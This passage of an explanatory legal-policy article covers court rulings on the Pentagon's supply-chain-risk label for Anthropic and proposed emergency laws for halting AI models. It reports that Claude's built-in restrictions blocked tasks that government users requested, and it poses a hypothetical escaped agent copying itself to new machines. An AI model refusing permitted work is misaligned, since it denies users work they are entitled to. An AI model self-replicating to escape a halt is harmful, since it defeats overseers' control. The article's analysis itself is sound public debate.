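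The D.C. Circuit left the designation before it in force throughout the case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges expected Anthropic to suffer "some irreparable harm" in the meantime and promised to work quickly. They ruled more than five months after refusing to pause the designation. The 180-day deadline for removing Claude ran out on September 2, 23 days before the ruling.

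### Did Anthropic deserve a hearing first?

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, which violated the company's right to free speech. She also ruled that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the measures took effect. In her final ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she accepts that a real emergency can justify acting first. Her example is freezing a suspected terrorist group's assets, because a warning would let the group move its money. Without such a reason, the government must notify an organization, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply at least in writing.

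Lin thought the Pentagon had no such reason. A few days before the announcement, Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security instead, and officials kept negotiating a contract afterwards. She concluded this was hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

A hearing might also have corrected a factual mistake in a Pentagon memo, which warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. According to evidence that the government didn't dispute, Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. So in an emergency, Anthropic would have to ask the Pentagon or the cloud companies that host these copies of Claude to halt them.

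The D.C. Circuit majority saw the case very differently, for reasons described in Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested, and the two sides had argued over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing operation overseas. The majority thought Hegseth had acted because of the contract term, not Anthropic's opinions. They also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

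Both rulings stood in late 2026 because they concern different laws. The government's appeal against Lin's injunction was still open in October. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that Hegseth skipped a notice that Congress required and that the ruling gives him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on November 20.

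If the September ruling survives, a government that calls a model an urgent danger has a good chance of keeping its order in place for months, even if a court expects the order to harm the developer. If Lin's reasoning prevails, officials could still halt an escaped agent without warning, but they would have to explain why they couldn't wait.

A developer fighting an export order like the one in June would start from a weaker position. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. The developer would mainly have to argue that the order violated the Constitution or exceeded the department's powers.

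### Should judges review a halt only after it takes effect?

Both emergency bills of July 2026 would let the government halt a model before hearing objections. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor has since revised, the Commerce Secretary would normally give the developer a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this if the danger was too imminent. No court could then intervene until a final order replaced the provisional one, up to 45 days later.

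Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to appeal an order to the department that gave it, and the department would have five days to decide, so the company would have an answer within a week. It could presumably sue after that.

Five days would be fast for an agency reviewing its own decision. Anthropic asked the Pentagon on April 17 to withdraw its supply chain risk designation (MLex, *Anthropic says supply chain risk designation 'fit for decision' on appeal*, 2026). The Pentagon refused about seven weeks later, in the first week of June (Miller, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, 2026). Agencies are also usually reluctant to admit mistakes, so a faster internal appeal may only bring an earlier refusal.

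The argument for reviewing a halt order after it takes effect is that an emergency may not leave time for a hearing first. A developer's lawyers could ask for more evidence and more time while an agent copied itself to new machines. If the halt proves mistaken, the developer loses money but can restart the model, whereas delaying a necessary halt could kill people. In 1981, the Supreme Court upheld a law that lets federal inspectors stop a surface mine immediately, before a hearing, if it poses an imminent danger to the public. The operator can request temporary relief and must get a response within five days.

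The argument against delaying court review for 45 days is that officials make mistakes that a short conversation would catch, as the Pentagon's memo and the No-IP case both suggest. An official who knows that no judge will look at the evidence for 45 days also has less reason to check it carefully. A government that wanted to punish a company could do most of the damage in that time, then withdraw the order before any court saw it.

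Acting first seems right in a real emergency, but a judge needs far less than 45 days to take a first look. US surveillance law handles this better. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve a wiretap on a suspected foreign agent at once, but must apply to a special court within seven days. The court's judges review secret evidence in private, which addresses the worry that a hearing would expose intelligence. Under a similar rule, Fable 5 would still have gone offline on the evening of June 12, but the government would have had to put its case to a judge by June 19, and the judge could have ended an unjustified halt well before the 18 days were up.
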